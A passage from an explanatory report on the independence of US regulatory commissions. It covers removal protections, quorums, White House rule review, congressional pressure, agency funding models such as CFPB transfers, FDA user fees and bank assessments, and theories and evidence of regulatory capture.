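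Even so, a minority member who votes no usually loses. The minority can influence the result if the chair wants its support. According to *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies*, published by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that works on communications policy, FCC chairs valued bipartisan votes because they were easier to defend before Congress, and minority members could get changes to a rule in exchange for their votes. This is an insider's recollection, and nobody has counted how often such exchanges happened.

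A commission's minority party has more power when a majority seat is empty. The FCC was split two to two for more than two years under President Biden. According to American Action Forum's *FCC Fully Staffed Priorities for the Fall*, it was deadlocked on net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, until the Senate confirmed Anna Gomez as the third Democrat in September 2023.

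Devins and Lewis concluded in 2008 that polarization delayed a President's majority on a commission, but made its members more likely to share his priorities once he had one. They called the claim about shared priorities "more impressionistic" than the rest of their article. In *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023), they were more pessimistic. After surveying political appointees and senior civil servants, they doubted that the usual design features produced either expertise or independence from the President.

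The rules seem to put real opponents on commissions. It's much less clear how often this changes a final decision, because none of these studies compares the same commission with and without a party cap.

### Commissions with one party or no quorum

Feinstein and Hemel noted in 2018 that a President could tilt a commission by filling his own party's seats quickly and stalling on the others. Since 2025 President Trump has gone further by dismissing opposition members. The FTC had only Republican members in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The SEC also became all-Republican when its last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026, though she was not dismissed. Trump also dismissed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, and three of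 the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

A one-party commission can still make rules and sue companies, but nobody inside it has a motive to publish a dissent. It stops working only if it loses its quorum, which at common law is a majority of its members. When a quorum is present, a majority of those present can decide. An executive agency whose head leaves can usually keep operating under an acting official, but the law rarely allows acting commissioners, so vacancies do more damage to a commission.

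*Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and October 2025. Some had lost it years earlier, and the causes included resignations and expired terms as well as dismissals. The NLRB, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regained their quorums by the end of 2025. The article lists the FCC as still without one in October 2025, but this appears to be a mistake, because the Senate had confirmed a third member that June. Levin (2026) explained in *The Particular Dangers of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC* that Gomez was the only Democrat left on the commission in July 2026, and that if Trump dismissed her, it would lack the three members needed for a quorum and could not adopt major rule changes.

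The Merit Systems Protection Board shows how a lost quorum can harm people who depend on an agency. Federal employees who believe they were wrongly dismissed must normally appeal to the board before they can go to court. The board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022, but the appeals court still refused to let employees skip it, calling the lack of a quorum a "temporary circumstance". The board lost its quorum again in 2025, while the administration was dismissing thousands of employees.

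Commissions can sometimes keep acting after losing members. The sole remaining member of the credit union agency declared that its statute lets one person form a quorum. Congress allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission to act with two members for six months after a vacancy. Bednar and Phillips studied 76 commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rule in their founding statutes, which has let commissions write their own flexible rules. They want courts to apply the common-law majority rule instead. That would protect group decisions, but it would also make it easier for a President to shut a commission down by dismissing members.

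They answer that such dismissals may be unconstitutional, since the President must see that the laws are faithfully executed and a commission without a quorum cannot execute them. The argument is reasonable but would be hard to win after *Slaughter*, because the Court relied partly on the same duty to justify removal at will. It would be safer for Congress to write quorum rules that let an agency short of members handle urgent cases but not adopt major new policy.

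### White House review of draft rules

OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, has worked under much the same procedure since President Clinton issued Executive Order 12866 in 1993:

1. The agency sends OIRA a list of planned rules and marks the significant ones. OIRA has ten working days to add others. A rule counts as significant if, for example, it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or raises novel legal or policy issues.
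2. For each significant rule, the agency submits a draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of costs and benefits. The most expensive rules also need a comparison with alternatives.
3. OIRA's staff study the draft and circulate it to other agencies and White House offices. They may also meet companies and campaign groups, and OIRA keeps a public record of those meetings.
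4. OIRA normally has up to 90 days, with extensions. It can clear the draft, often after the agency makes changes, or return it with written reasons. The agency can also withdraw the draft. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute can go up to the President.
5. The agency publishes the proposal and collects public comments. It then sends the final version through OIRA again.

The agency remains the legal author of the rule, but it generally may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes its review. OIRA can therefore obtain changes without formally rejecting the rule, because an agency that wants it out soon has a reason to compromise.

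Independent regulatory agencies were exempt from this process for more than four decades. When President Reagan created the first version in 1981, the Justice Department thought he could legally include them but warned that he might lose in court. According to Devins and Lewis, he also wanted to avoid a fight with Congress while he was trying to cut taxes. Clinton asked the independent agencies for planning documents but not for their draft rules.

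President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which made three main changes:

- Rules. Independent agencies must send their significant proposed and final rules to OIRA before publishing them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks.
- Legal interpretation. The President's and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law bind all executive branch employees. Nobody may take a different position in a rule, guidance or a lawsuit without permission.
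- Budgets. The Office of Management and Budget reviews how independent agencies spend their money and may block spending on particular activities where the law allows. It also sets performance standards for the agencies' heads.

The second change may prove the most important because a binding legal opinion can affect individual enforcement cases as well as rules, whereas OIRA reviews only the rules. Whether an agency sues a company often depends on how it reads a broad phrase such as "unfair" practices.

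In May 2025, the White House gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) much more detailed instructions. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations with the budget office and other agencies, proposing the new rules within nine months and finishing them within eighteen. It also called for the NRC to decide within eighteen months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to reconsider the model of radiation risk behind its safety limits. Before 2025, the commissioners would have decided for themselves whether to reopen such questions. Executive Order 14300 is a separate order, but it depends on the same claim that the President may direct an independent agency's policy.

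The effect was smaller at the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Democratic Party committees sued over the clause on legal interpretation, fearing that a Republican President could dictate how the FEC read election law. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the committees had not shown that the White House was applying the clause to the FEC or was about to. The FEC had also lost its quorum that spring, so it could not decide enforcement cases.

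In 2025, commissioners who refused to follow the order could still have cited their protection from dismissal. Most can no longer rely on that protection, so the order is now much easier to enforce.

### How Congress applies pressure

Congressional committees can call commissioners to hearings, demand documents and criticize decisions in public. They also shape agencies' annual budgets, except at agencies with their own income. Congress can also block a rule with an appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use its money for a stated purpose. For years it has used one to stop the SEC from finishing a rule that would make public companies disclose their political spending. A rider doesn't change the statute that authorizes the rule, and it usually attracts little attention inside a large budget bill.

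The FTC's experience around 1980 started a long academic debate about how much power Congress has over agencies. In the 1970s the commission became very active, and its proposals included restricting television advertising aimed at children. Congress turned against it, passed a law in 1980 limiting its powers, and briefly let its funding lapse. Many observers thought Congress had brought a runaway agency under control.

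Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued instead, in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), that the FTC had been following Congress all along. The senators on its oversight subcommittee had wanted an active commission for most of the 1970s, but by 1979 most of them had left and their successors wanted less regulation. Weingast and Moran tested their argument by comparing the FTC's mix of cases with subcommittee members' scores from a liberal lobby group that rates voting records, and found that the mix changed with the scores.

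On their theory, a committee rarely needs to punish anyone. Commissioners know the committee influences their budget and careers, so they anticipate what it wants. A lack of hearings may then mean the committee is satisfied rather than inattentive.

The political scientist Terry Moe criticized this work in 1987. The FTC's revival had begun around 1970 under chairs appointed by President Nixon, yet the theory gave the President almost no role. Moe also thought that budget cuts and new laws were clumsy tools for directing an agency, and that most legislators had little reason to monitor one closely. His most persuasive point is that if both quiet committees and angry ones count as evidence of control, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. A correlation with committee scores also cannot show who was responsible if Presidents, senators and public opinion all moved in the same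 direction.

Moe's 1985 study of the NLRB found that Presidents, congressional committees, courts and the state of the economy all influenced the board's decisions, and that its staff and the parties adapted to the board. If unions expect an unfriendly board, they bring only their strongest cases, so their success rate may barely fall even if the board has become much tougher. Success rates alone can therefore understate political influence. An earlier study by Moe, which Devins and Lewis cite, found that decisions at independent agencies shifted gradually with the President's party between 1947 and 1977.

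So Congress probably had real influence over the FTC, though less than Weingast and Moran claimed. It may have less influence today. In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, Devins (2026) argues that power in Congress has passed from committees, which were often bipartisan, to party leaders, who have little interest in defending an agency against a President of their own party. As an older sign of this weakness, Devins and Lewis report that from 1973 to 1998 members of Congress introduced bills against only 37 of about 1,000 executive orders, and three of the bills became law.

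Individual members of Congress still press agencies directly. Jamison (2026) writes in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* that some try to dictate decisions and tell agency leaders, "You belong to us." Such pressure can serve voters or a company in the member's district, and the agency may find it hard to tell which.

### The case for political control, and the case against

The main policy argument for political control is that voters should be able to change how the government regulates them. They elect the President but not FTC commissioners, so they can vote out a President who appoints bad commissioners or lets them pursue unpopular policies. A President can also weigh goals that a specialist agency might neglect and settle conflicts between agencies, which is part of OIRA's job.

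Defenders of independence reply that this is a weak form of accountability. A voter has one vote every four years to cover every issue, and a President in his second term cannot run again. Voters also need to know who made a decision, and if a White House aide privately tells an agency chair to drop a case, they may never find out. The accountability argument is therefore stronger for general rules, which agencies must publish and explain, than for decisions about individual companies.

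Favouritism is most dangerous in those decisions. A regulator under political control can approve a friendly company's merger and investigate a critic. Levin warns of an FCC that lets broadcasters grow only if their news coverage favours the party in power. Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed FTC commissioner, told NPR that independence lets commissions decide "on the merits, about the facts".

Supporters of presidential control can answer that commissioners have favourites too, and that courts can overturn arbitrary decisions whoever made them. But while a company can challenge an order against it, courts will rarely review an agency's choice not to bring a case. A President who protects a friendly company by having an agency do nothing therefore runs little legal risk. A vote by several commissioners, with published dissents, would at least make such a choice easier to see.

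The other objection is that rules could change with every President. When Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, some members feared that monetary policy would swing between loose and tight depending on the party in office. Companies planning long-term investments have a similar worry about regulation.

Independence did not prevent policy reversals at the FCC. The commission adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, each time after its majority changed, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Supporters of political control can also argue that policy should change when voters choose a different party. That is a good argument where the change reflects what voters wanted, but reversals still make it hard for a company to plan a plant that has to last thirty years.

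Some of the stability may come from the permanent staff instead. *Divided Agencies* (Feinstein and Wood, 2023) finds that civil servants tend to be more moderate than the political appointees above them and can steady an agency when its leadership swings between left and right. It also finds that agencies whose staff and leaders disagree act more cautiously, and that this caution is beneficial. Staff can have this steadying effect only if their jobs are reasonably secure, and the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the President's power of dismissal extends to them.

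## Who pays for the regulator

Congress can best pressure regulators that need a new budget every year. Some agencies don't need one because they charge the companies they regulate or, in the CFPB's case, draw on the Federal Reserve. This frees them from the appropriations committees but can make them depend on whoever funds them instead.

### Four sources of money

Congress funds the Consumer Product Safety Commission through annual appropriations, so the agency may spend only what Congress approves each year. If the two chambers and the President can't agree on a budget, most agencies funded this way have to stop much of their work. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described budget talks as deadlocked three weeks before funding was due to run out on 11 December 2026.

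Fees spare taxpayers the expense of funding the SEC and the NRC, but they don't make the agencies less dependent on Congress, which still decides how much they may spend. The SEC charges stock exchanges a small fee on share sales and adjusts the rate so that the proceeds match its appropriation. In May 2025 it had collected enough for the year and cut the rate to zero, which did not affect its budget. The NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges for reviewing applications.

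Companies can exploit a regulator's dependence on Congress for its budget. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until 2008. The two companies paid for the agency, but it needed a vote of Congress each year to spend the money. According to the agency's 2006 report on Fannie Mae, the company's lobbyists responded to an investigation of its accounts by trying to get Congress to withhold part of the agency's budget until the agency had a new director. Congress later let the successor agency charge the two companies without an annual vote.

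The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, already worked that way. It gets almost all its money from an industry assessment, a compulsory charge on regulated companies. Each bank pays twice a year, mainly according to its size, and the OCC sets the rates. The CFPB also doesn't depend on annual votes for its funding, but its money comes from the Federal Reserve, so the lenders it regulates don't pay for it directly.

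| Source of money | Example | Who sets the amount | Who can cut it | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Congress, every year | Congress, by voting for less or failing to agree | Appropriations committees, the White House and anyone who can lobby them |
| Fees offset against appropriations | SEC, NRC | Congress, every year | Congress, in the same ways | The same people; the companies paying also have a reason to want a small budget |
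| Industry assessments outside appropriations | OCC | The agency | The agency, or Congress by changing the statute; banks can also leave | The agency's head, and companies that can choose another regulator |
| Transfers from the Federal Reserve | CFPB | The director, up to a cap | The director, or Congress by changing the statute | Whoever can dismiss the director |

The biggest difference is that an agency on annual appropriations loses its money if Congress does nothing, while the OCC and the CFPB keep theirs until Congress passes a new law. Either chamber can therefore threaten an agency on annual appropriations by refusing to pass its funding.

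### How the CFPB gets its money

Every quarter, the CFPB's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it. A statutory formula caps the total for each year:

Cap = a fixed percentage × the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009 × the growth in labor costs since then

The percentage was originally 12%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*, the cap rose from $598 million in fiscal year 2013 to $823 million in 2025. The bureau can also keep unspent money for later years.

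Trade associations for payday lenders, which make small loans at high interest, challenged this arrangement after the bureau restricted how their members could collect payments. The Constitution forbids spending public money without "Appropriations made by Law", and the lenders argued that a permanent transfer, in an amount the director chose, was not an appropriation. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024).

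Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a specified source for designated purposes. The lenders objected that the director chose the amount, but early Congresses had often appropriated "sums not exceeding" a figure and left the exact amount to the executive. They also objected that the funding never expired. Thomas answered that the Constitution sets a time limit only for army appropriations, and that the first Congress let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from what they collected.

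Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in dissent that the bureau could now "bankroll its own agenda without any congressional control or oversight", the ABA Journal reported. "Any" was too strong, because Congress could still rewrite the formula.

A year later, Congress cut the percentage from 12% to 6.5% in a budget law of 4 July 2025, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rest of the formula stayed the same, so the new cap is about 54% of the old one. For the 2025 fiscal year, the cap is $446 million under the new formula and $823 million under the old, according to Congressional Research Service (2026). Republicans used a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the minority could not block the cut. A united majority can therefore cut an agency's standing funding, although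 such funding does protect the agency when Congress can't agree.

### Whether the Federal Reserve had earnings to transfer

The cap limits how much a director may request, but the bureau requested no money for the third quarter of fiscal year 2025 and drew on its reserves instead. Russell Vought had become acting director in February 2025 while also running the White House budget office.

In November 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave him a legal reason to continue. By statute, the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the office read "earnings" as profits. On that reading, the Federal Reserve had nothing to transfer, because since 2022 it had paid out more in interest than it earned.

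Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends that view. It points out that Congress let some other financial bodies charge the industry or draw on the Federal Reserve without a limit, but tied the CFPB's funding to "combined earnings". If the phrase covers all revenue, the word "earnings" seems to limit very little. The argument has some basis, since people often use "earnings" to mean profits.

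Federal district judges Amy Berman Jackson (December 2025), Edward Davila (March 2026) and Ann Aiken (September 2026) still rejected the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. All three held that "combined earnings" means revenue before expenses. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026), Aiken noted that the office had calculated profits inconsistently, because it subtracted interest and no other expense. Davila warned that the office's reading would cause "intermittent defunding" whenever interest rates moved against the Federal Reserve. Jackson observed that the transfers had continued without trouble after 2022, despite the Federal Reserve's losses. That history makes the new reading look like a way to cut off the CFPB's funding.

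Aiken also held that the director has a duty to request what the bureau needs. Congress had decided to fund the agency, so by refusing to ask, Vought had in effect taken over Congress's power to decide government spending. She declared his decision unlawful but did not order a payment because the fiscal year was almost over. The bureau had already appealed Davila's ruling in May (CFPB, *Notice of Appeal*, 2026).

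### The CFPB in late 2026

The bureau resumed its requests after Jackson's ruling. It received $145 million for the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year and requested $75.8 million for the third, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). It requested $51.7 million for the fourth, according to CFPB's *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026). It requested nothing for the first quarter, so the year's total was $272.5 million, about 58% of the new cap, which JD Supra reports as $466.8 million for that year. Vought made the third-quarter request under protest and wrote that the bureau could do its job with a "significantly smaller budget", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year* (2026).

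By September 2026, the Federal Reserve's finances had recovered enough to allow transfers even under the Justice Department's reading. Vought had left the bureau, and Mark Paoletta was running it until the Senate voted on a permanent director.

The bureau now does much less. It began one public enforcement action between July 2025 and June 2026 and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). The bureau says it prefers to settle problems voluntarily and focus on cases with identifiable victims. Its staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to GAO figures cited in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, an article in the critical newsletter Popular Information.

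All eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the CFPB's funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). After Democrats won the midterm elections, Maxine Waters made permanent CFPB funding part of her campaign to chair the House Financial Services Committee. Such a law is unlikely without support from Republicans and President Trump, according to National Law Review's *Maxine Waters' Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee* (2026).

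Congress designed the CFPB's funding to protect the bureau from hostile legislators. But since the director lost protection from dismissal in 2020, a President who dislikes the bureau has been able to install a director who requests as little money as possible. Courts can order the director to request money, but they can't easily make the director use it to bring cases.

### Whether user fees made the FDA lenient

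Charging the industry avoids some of these problems, but critics say it makes regulators lenient. Researchers have studied this most closely at the FDA, which has charged drug companies user fees since 1992. These fees now fund about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million.

A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. In return for the fees, the industry received deadlines for the FDA's decisions. The FDA aims to decide at least 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. The agency can meet a deadline by rejecting the drug or asking for more data. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry.

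Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined these deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They looked at drugs whose active ingredients were new to the US market and found that, once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The differences were large:

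- The odds that the manufacturer later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).
- The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).
- The odds that the manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5).

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems. The true effect on withdrawals could be small or enormous.

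FDA staff replied in the same journal that the dataset contained errors and the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but maintained that the pattern remained. A longer 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

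In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had later safety events, such as new warnings, at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Downing's team was a different one and used more recent data, so the association is probably real.

The cause is harder to establish. Difficult applications take longer to review, so their reviews may end near the deadline even if nobody is rushing. Downing's team also found fewer safety problems among products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that some applications are easier. Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) found that drugs from after the 1992 law received a black-box warning or left the market more often than earlier drugs, at 26.7 per hundred drugs against 21.2. But the FDA may also have become quicker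 to issue warnings.

None of these studies separates the effect of the fees from the effect of the deadlines. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might rush in the same way. In 2003, Carpenter and other co-authors found that reviews became faster when the FDA had more staff, regardless of whether fees or taxes paid for them. But the fees and deadlines were part of the same bargain, and the industry would hardly have accepted the fees without the deadlines.

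Faster reviews also help patients who need the drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. So the industry's fees seem to have sped up reviews, probably with some loss of safety, and the public may still have benefited overall.

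### Banks that choose their regulator

Banks have some choice of regulator, unlike drug companies, which can't take an application to another US agency if they dislike the FDA. A national charter puts a bank under the OCC, while a state charter puts it under a state regulator together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011, a bank could also become a savings institution, or thrift, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A bank that changes its charter usually pays its fees to the new regulator instead of the old one.

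The OTS, like the OCC, was funded by assessments. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS. The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, paid as much as 15% of the agency's assessment income, according to a 2010 review by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC. Washington Mutual's failure in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history.

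*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 Senate subcommittee report, describes how examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008. In those years, their superiors took no public enforcement action to correct the bank's lending. The two steps they took in 2008, a board resolution and a memorandum of understanding, were informal and confidential. In an email, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and generally barred banks under serious enforcement orders from changing charters.

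The fees clearly gave the OTS a reason to please Washington Mutual, but it's less certain that they caused the agency's leniency. Thrifts specialized in mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor. Many officials at the time sincerely believed that banks could manage their own risks, and large institutions under other regulators got into trouble too.

Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tested the role of fees more directly in a working paper, *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. A bank's fee rises with its assets, but the rate changes abruptly at certain sizes, which let them separate the effect of the fee from that of size. They found that regulators were more lenient toward banks that paid higher fees. Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve reported in 2014 that regulators also rated banks that had just switched to them more highly than similar banks they already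 supervised. Both results are what we would expect if regulators compete for banks.

The best-known comparison of bank regulators is *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi. Regulators are usually hard to compare because different banks choose different ones. The economists avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Both use the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

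Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, the same banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits. In states with a larger gap between federal and state ratings, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid, so the federal examiners' strictness was probably at least partly justified.

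Fees could explain the gap. Most state regulators depend on fees they lose if a bank switches to a national charter, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC generally did not charge these banks for examinations. But state and federal regulators differ in many other ways. Agarwal and his co-authors attributed part of the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and part to their more limited resources. They found no support for the idea that self-interest, including the hope of a later job in banking, explained it. The study is strong evidence that regulators apply the same rules differently, but only weak evidence that fees are the reason.

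### What gives a paying company leverage

Companies pay in all these cases, but the power they gain varies widely, depending on whether they can withhold the money, renegotiate it or take it to a rival regulator.

A nuclear plant operator can do none of these. A statute and a published rule set its fee, it loses its licence if it doesn't pay, and no other agency can license the plant. It can complain to Congress, as developers of new reactors did about the NRC's hourly charges before Congress lowered them in 2024, but a company can lobby Congress however the regulator is funded.

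A drug company also has to pay and can't choose another regulator. Its leverage comes from the renewal of the fee law every five years, when the FDA needs a new agreement to keep most of its drug reviewers. Congress could reduce this leverage by making the fees permanent and setting the review deadlines separately.

A national bank must pay the OCC for as long as it keeps its national charter, but it can give up that charter, and the OCC loses more revenue when a large bank does so. A company usually has even more power over a private auditor it hires, because it can also negotiate the fee and decline to renew the contract.

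A regulator funded by fees also depends more on each company when fewer companies pay. Thousands of banks could share the cost of a single banking regulator, so losing one would barely reduce its income. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended on Washington Mutual for up to 15% of its assessments. A regulator of frontier AI developers would have only a few companies to charge, and each might pay a larger share than that. It could charge them without risking its independence only if they couldn't switch to another regulator and had no say in the amount.

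## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

The Office of Thrift Supervision had a financial reason to please Washington Mutual, but that doesn't prove the bank captured it. Regulators go easy on companies for many reasons, and critics often call an agency captured simply because they dislike its decisions. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom (2013) calls the idea "much-abused" and gives the standard definition of capture as a process that directs policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of a regulated industry.

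*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) adds two conditions to this definition. The shift must be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision isn't enough. The industry must have caused it deliberately, so a rule that merely happens to benefit companies doesn't count. Capture can occur in the legislature that writes a law as well as in the agency that applies it. Unions and activists could in principle capture a regulator too, but most of the research is about companies.

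### A worked case

Suppose an agency proposes a rule that would cost each of five firms $200 million and give each of 100 million households $20. The firms would lose $1 billion and the households would gain $2 billion, so society would be $1 billion better off.

Almost no household has a reason to fight for the rule. Reading the proposal and writing to the agency would take time worth more than $20, and a household gets the $20 whether or not it helps. But each firm would profit from spending up to $200 million if that would stop the rule, even if the other four did nothing. A campaign for the rule would raise $500,000 if one household in a thousand gave $5, while the firms would have $10 million if they spent 1% of what they stood to lose.

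The firms might still fail. The agency's staff may believe in the rule, or another company may lobby for it because it sells the equipment the rule requires. And if the agency does drop the rule, there are several possible explanations besides capture:

- The firms persuaded it with good evidence. They may have shown that the rule would really cost them $3 billion, in which case dropping it serves the public. Agencies need companies to supply this kind of information.
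- Voters chose less regulation. A new President or Congress may have promised it during an election. This is harder to judge if the five firms paid for the campaign, but Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency starts by itself.
- The agency lacked the staff to finish the work. This would point to capture only if the firms had worked to cut its budget.
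- Officials made an honest mistake, perhaps by underestimating the benefit to households. A long series of mistakes that all favour the firms would be suspicious, though it could also come from relying on the firms' data.

### How capture might happen

The oldest of the main theories links capture to an agency's age. In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which public anger leads Congress to create a commission, which starts out energetically. The public then loses interest, and only the industry stays engaged with the commission's work. The commission becomes cautious, and in old age it mainly protects the companies it regulates. If Bernstein was right, older commissions should be more captured than younger ones. The FTC is a counterexample, since it was more than fifty years old when it became aggressive in the 1970s.

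The economist George Stigler doubted that regulation usually had an honest beginning. He argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a government can keep out competitors and hold up prices in ways that companies can't. His examples were state weight limits for trucks and occupational licensing, and legislatures created most of these rules. His theory predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake, as in the worked case. But Stigler was mainly interested in companies that wanted regulation, while the five firms want to avoid it.

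Sam Peltzman, another economist, extended the theory in 1976. He argued that politicians would not give an industry everything it wants, because they need votes as well as industry support. He expected regulated prices to settle between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and regulators to favour producers in recessions and consumers in booms. On his theory, the households would get at least part of their $20 if enough of them would notice the loss and vote on it.

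Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled a regulator who hides information for a firm. In their model, Congress does not know whether the firm's costs are high or low, but the agency sometimes finds out. Suppose a firm can provide a service for $60 million, but Congress thinks the cost may be $80 million and is willing to pay that much. The firm keeps the extra $20 million only if the agency's officials stay silent, so it would give them up to that amount, perhaps through later jobs. Congress could reward the agency for reporting the true cost. It could also tie the payment more closely to what the firm spends, which makes hiding the true cost less profitable but gives the firm less reason to save money. The model predicts that capture is most likely where a company knows a great deal that politicians can't check.

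The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for a form of influence that needs no payment. Regulators may come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing, because they deal with its people constantly, admire them or see themselves as part of the same group. If Kwak is right, a ban on gifts and industry jobs would not be enough to prevent capture.

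Carpenter and Moss expect companies to use cultural capture mostly to weaken rules. All firms in an industry can agree that regulation costs too much, whereas barriers to new competitors help some firms and hurt others. Carpenter and Moss define cultural capture the same way as any other capture, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if companies set out to create it and it harmed the public.

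### What counts as proof

Stigler thought researchers should infer the purpose of a law from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that this makes capture too easy to find. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

Kip Viscusi's 1992 account of the federal limits on cotton dust in factories shows why capture is hard to prove. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and Viscusi inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss argue that the limits could also have survived because people supported them, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change.

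They propose that anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

In the worked example, the estimate of a $1 billion gain would meet the first requirement if it survived criticism, and the withdrawal of the rule would meet the second in that instance. Meeting the third would require evidence of what the firms did, such as records of meetings or a threat to have Congress cut the agency's budget.

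The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because companies have good reasons not to leave such evidence. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the whole definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are more common. The standard is sensible for historians assigning blame and for politicians who want to abolish an agency because industry has captured it. It's too strict for people designing a new agency, who can reasonably forbid officials to own shares in the companies they regulate without first proving that doing so has corrupted anyone.

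Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. If the five firms got the agency to soften the rule so that society gained $400 million instead of $1 billion, that would be weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, or with a new law and agency in its place. The distinction depends on results, not officials' motives, so an agency that cared only about pleasing the firms would still be weakly captured if the public gained on balance. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The case studies in their book support this, but nobody has counted how many systems are weakly or strongly captured.

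Stigler and his followers usually recommended deregulation as the cure for capture. That makes sense if an industry is using regulation to block competitors, but it would make things worse if the industry has weakened rules that the public needs. Carpenter and Moss call this weakening corrosive capture, and they think most complaints of recent decades have been about it. The remedy for a severe case is to replace the rules or the agency with something stronger.

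### The airline board and the railroad commission

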